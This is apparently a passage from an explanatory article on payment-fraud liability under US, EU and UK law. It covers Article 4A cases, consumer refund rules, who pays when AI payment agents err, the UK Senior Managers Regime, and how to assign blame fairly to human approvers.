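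Neither court required a person to examine every order. BancorpSouth had no particular reason to suspect the transfer to Cyprus and had offered its customer a stronger control. Patco's bank had a warning for each theft and a system that could act on it. Before relying on its bank's fraud scores, the invoice firm should therefore ask what the bank does when a score is high.

### When the customer's own staff send the money

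Suppose the invoice firm banks in New York, and two managers approve the Friday payment after reading the forged email. The firm has authorised the order, because its managers intended to send that amount to that account. The bank's security procedure verifies who sent the order, so its quality doesn't affect who bears the loss.

Studco Building Systems, an American manufacturer, lost more than $550,000 after fraudsters sent it new bank details for its steel supplier in 2018. Studco paid the money into somebody else's account at a credit union. A trial judge ordered the credit union to repay it, but the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that order in 2025. Under Article 4A, the payee's bank may rely on the account number unless it actually knows that the name and number belong to different people. The credit union's software had produced warnings about mismatched names, but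 nobody had read them, so the court found no actual knowledge.

Unread warnings counted against Patco's bank but protected Studco's credit union because the courts applied different parts of the statute. Calling the supplier protects a business against a fraudulently changed account number better than any claim it is likely to have against a bank.

### Refunds for consumers

A separate federal statute, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, covers consumers' electronic payments in the United States. US, EU and UK consumer law distinguishes between a payment someone else made without the consumer's permission and one the consumer was tricked into making.

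| Where | Somebody else pays without permission | The consumer pays because of a lie |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The bank refunds. The consumer's share is at most $50 after prompt notice of a lost card or code, and can be $500 or more after a delay | No general federal right to a refund |
| EU, current rules | The bank refunds at once. The consumer may owe up to €50, or everything if the bank proves gross negligence | No general right to a refund |
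| EU, new regulation | The bank refunds by the next business day unless it has grounds to suspect fraud or gross negligence | A full refund if the fraudster posed as the consumer's own bank |
| UK | The bank refunds by the next business day. The consumer may owe up to £35, or everything after gross negligence | A refund of up to £85,000 for most domestic transfers, less an excess of up to £100 |

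The Court of Justice of the European Union clarified the EU's current rule on 15 October 2026, in a case about a Polish woman who was selling something online. She followed a false link and entered her login on a copy of her bank's website, and a thief took about €700. Her bank refused a refund, calling her grossly negligent. According to the Court's *Payment services* (2026), the bank had to refund her first and could then claim the money back if it proved gross negligence. A bank may withhold an immediate refund only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports those grounds to the authorities.

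Who has to sue matters because few people will go to court over €700. European Law Blog's *Payment Fraud and Consumer Protection in EU Law* reports that Polish banks generally refused refunds, though refusal was meant to be an exception, and left customers to sue. Under the judgment, the bank must refund the customer first and sue if it wants the money back.

The new Payment Services Regulation would weaken that protection by letting a bank delay a refund when it has objective grounds to suspect gross negligence. It would also give consumers a right to a refund when a fraudster impersonates their bank, provided they promptly tell both the bank and the police. Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) adds that this right would not cover consumers who acted fraudulently or with gross negligence, and that the bank would have to prove either one. Investment and romance scams fall outside the right, and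 so would an invoice from a false supplier.

The regulation is close to adoption. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position in October 2026, and the European Parliament's economic affairs committee has since backed the text. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) gives 14 December as the provisional date for the full Parliament's vote. If the regulation is published in early 2027, the main refund rules would apply between November 2028 and January 2029.

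The UK already goes further by requiring the payer's bank to reimburse most deceived consumers and letting it recover half from the payee's bank (Freshfields, *Agentic AI in the payments chain*, 2026). This gives the payee's bank a reason to close accounts that thieves use. The scheme also covers very small businesses and small charities, but a firm that pays 10,000 invoices a month is far too large to qualify. In the EU, a business and its bank may agree to drop several of the liability rules that protect consumers, so the firm has to check its contract to see which ones apply.

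### When an agent makes the mistake

An agent can exceed its mandate, follow an instruction that was too vague, or be deceived by a fraudster. The table gives the likely result for each. Freshfields found no guidance on who pays when an agent exceeds a customer's spending limit, so several of these results are uncertain.

| What the agent did | US business | US consumer | EU or UK consumer |
|---|---|---|---|
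| Exceeded its limit | The firm probably pays, unless the bank ignored a recorded limit | Unsettled, but the consumer may pay until she tells the bank to stop accepting the agent's payments | Unsettled. She can argue that she never consented to this payment |
| Followed a vague instruction | The firm pays | The consumer probably pays | The consumer probably pays |
| Believed a fraudster | The firm pays if the agent stayed within its authority | Probably no refund | Unsettled where the law protects deceived consumers |

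Suppose the invoice firm's agent has a limit of $100,000 but sends $480,000 because of a fault in the gateway. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it. On that view the order is the firm's own. If a court instead found the order unauthorised, the bank could show that it arrived with valid credentials and passed the agreed security procedure.

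The firm might then argue that no "person" caused the order, only software. The bank would reply that the employees who set up the agent caused it indirectly. The statute's drafters were not thinking of AI agents, but its wording seems to favour the bank, so the firm should not rely on winning that argument.

A firm is safer if it gives the bank its limit in a record. If the bank has agreed to refuse any order above $100,000 without a second person's approval and then accepts one, it has failed to follow the firm's instruction and can't use the security procedure to shift the loss to the firm. A limit that exists only in the firm's gateway gives the firm no such claim. The instruction must also be clear. Choice's email about foreign transfers did not count because it only asked whether a restriction was possible.

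Under the US regulation that implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, a payment counts as authorised if it is made by someone to whom the consumer gave her card or login, even if that person spends more than she allowed. She is protected once she tells the bank that the person may no longer make payments. This rule suits a relative who borrows a card, but it is unclear whether it also covers a company whose agent holds the consumer's login.

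In the EU and the UK, a payment needs the payer's consent, so a consumer who allowed an agent to spend €200 can argue that she did not authorise a payment of €2,000. If she is right, an EU bank must refund her before it argues that giving the agent her login was grossly negligent. The bank could answer that she approved the agent's access through strong customer authentication, which requires two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a fingerprint. Freshfields suggests giving the agent a limited token that records this earlier check, but notes that no current rule expressly allows anything other than a human to authenticate.

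A vague instruction makes it harder for the customer to argue that a payment was unauthorised. If the invoice firm tells its agent to "pay valid supplier invoices", the forged invoice may look valid, and paying it would then fall within the authority the firm gave. A signed mandate with an exact limit would at least help to show whether the agent disobeyed. Davidovic and Tourpe warn that existing rules make it hard to separate unauthorised use from the user's negligence when an agent invents a fact and sends money to the wrong place.

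The British reimbursement rules protect a consumer who has been deceived. If a fraudster deceives her agent while she is asleep, she may not have been deceived herself. A regulator could treat deceiving the agent as deceiving her, and Freshfields thinks the present scheme might serve as a model for agents' payments. It also warns that banks' total losses could then be large, because agents can authorise many payments quickly.

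The customer or the bank may try to recover the money from the company that supplied the agent, but success depends mostly on the contract. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software put on the market from 9 December 2026, compensate people for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for money sent to the wrong account. The invoice firm should therefore agree with its supplier before installation whether the supplier will pay if the agent exceeds its limit, and up to what amount.

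### Naming a person inside the firm

Whoever bears the loss, the firm's board will want to know who inside the firm was responsible. Under the UK's Senior Managers Regime, which covers banks and most other financial firms, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, so responsibility is assigned before anything goes wrong. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise that manager, provided it shows that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

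Parliament created the regime after the 2008 financial crisis, when senior bankers had escaped penalties by saying that they did not know what was happening or that a committee had decided. A named manager can't easily use either excuse. She also has a personal reason to ask for better controls before anything goes wrong, and the authority to pay for them.

TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and many lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 after finding that he had not done enough to make sure the main supplier was ready. He was responsible for overseeing the supplier, although he did not write the faulty software.

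The same reasoning would apply to a bank that buys an agent from a supplier. Freshfields says that senior managers remain responsible for AI risks in their areas even if the firm neither develops nor licenses agents. It is less clear how much they must do, and a parliamentary committee has asked the FCA to explain what level of assurance it expects from senior managers before their firms use AI.

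### When the nearest person takes the blame

The regime names people with power over the system, but many firms name the person who clicked "approve". The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the danger in "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019). She argued that the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the reputation of the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

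One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the crew lost control of the aircraft. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes. Elish pointed out that automation had left them with little practice in flying by hand at high altitude, then returned control to them in a confusing emergency.

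The clerk in the earlier example, who approved 300 invoices in a day, is in a similar position. She did not choose the agent, set the limit or design the screen. If she worked eight hours without a break, she had 96 seconds for each invoice. After a fraud, the firm can dismiss her without changing anything that caused it.

Elish's cases show how this happens, but not how often. Some approvers are careless, and approvers would have less reason to check if their firm never held them responsible. But a firm can give approvers the individual feedback recommended earlier without treating every missed fraud as misconduct.

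### What makes the blame fair

Even a good approver will miss some wrong payments. Suppose the treasury manager reviews 1,200 escalated payments a year, 12 of them are wrong, and she catches 90% of wrong payments. The chance that she misses at least one during the year is 1 − 0.9^12, or about 72%. If the firm blames her whenever a wrong payment gets through, it will probably blame her within a year even though she does the job well.

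The firm should judge her instead by the steps she was able to take. Because payments are escalated to her, she should already have the power to keep them on hold and no personal stake in their release. She also needs enough time. At ten minutes per review, she could handle at most 48 payments in an eight-hour day if she did nothing else. Finally, she needs the evidence described earlier, including the account change, an independent phone number for the supplier and an accurate view of what her approval will release.

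It is fair to hold her responsible if she had all this and approved the Friday invoice without calling the supplier, but not if she called the old number and an accomplice at the supplier confirmed the new account. For cases in between, the firm can show the same payment to several other trained approvers under the same conditions. If most of them also approve it, the fault probably lies in the screen, the workload or the procedure.

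Other people should answer for the decisions they control.

| Decision | Who should answer for it | What that person needs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's authority limit | The finance director | Error counts from logs the agent can't edit, and the power to lower the limit |
| The change to the supplier's account | The employee who recorded it | A rule requiring a call to the old number, and time to make it |
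| The approval of one payment | The treasury manager | The evidence, time and authority described above |
| The gateway's checks | The head of the team that runs it | Test results, and the power to stop payments when a check fails |
| The number of reviewers | The finance director | Records of how many payments wait and how long each review takes |

The treasury manager should be able to report in writing that she has too many payments to check. If the finance director refuses her another reviewer, he should answer for the frauds she misses because of the workload. Choice Escrow bore its loss because it had refused, in writing, a safeguard it could have used. The same principle can apply to a director who refuses a safeguard on behalf of his staff.
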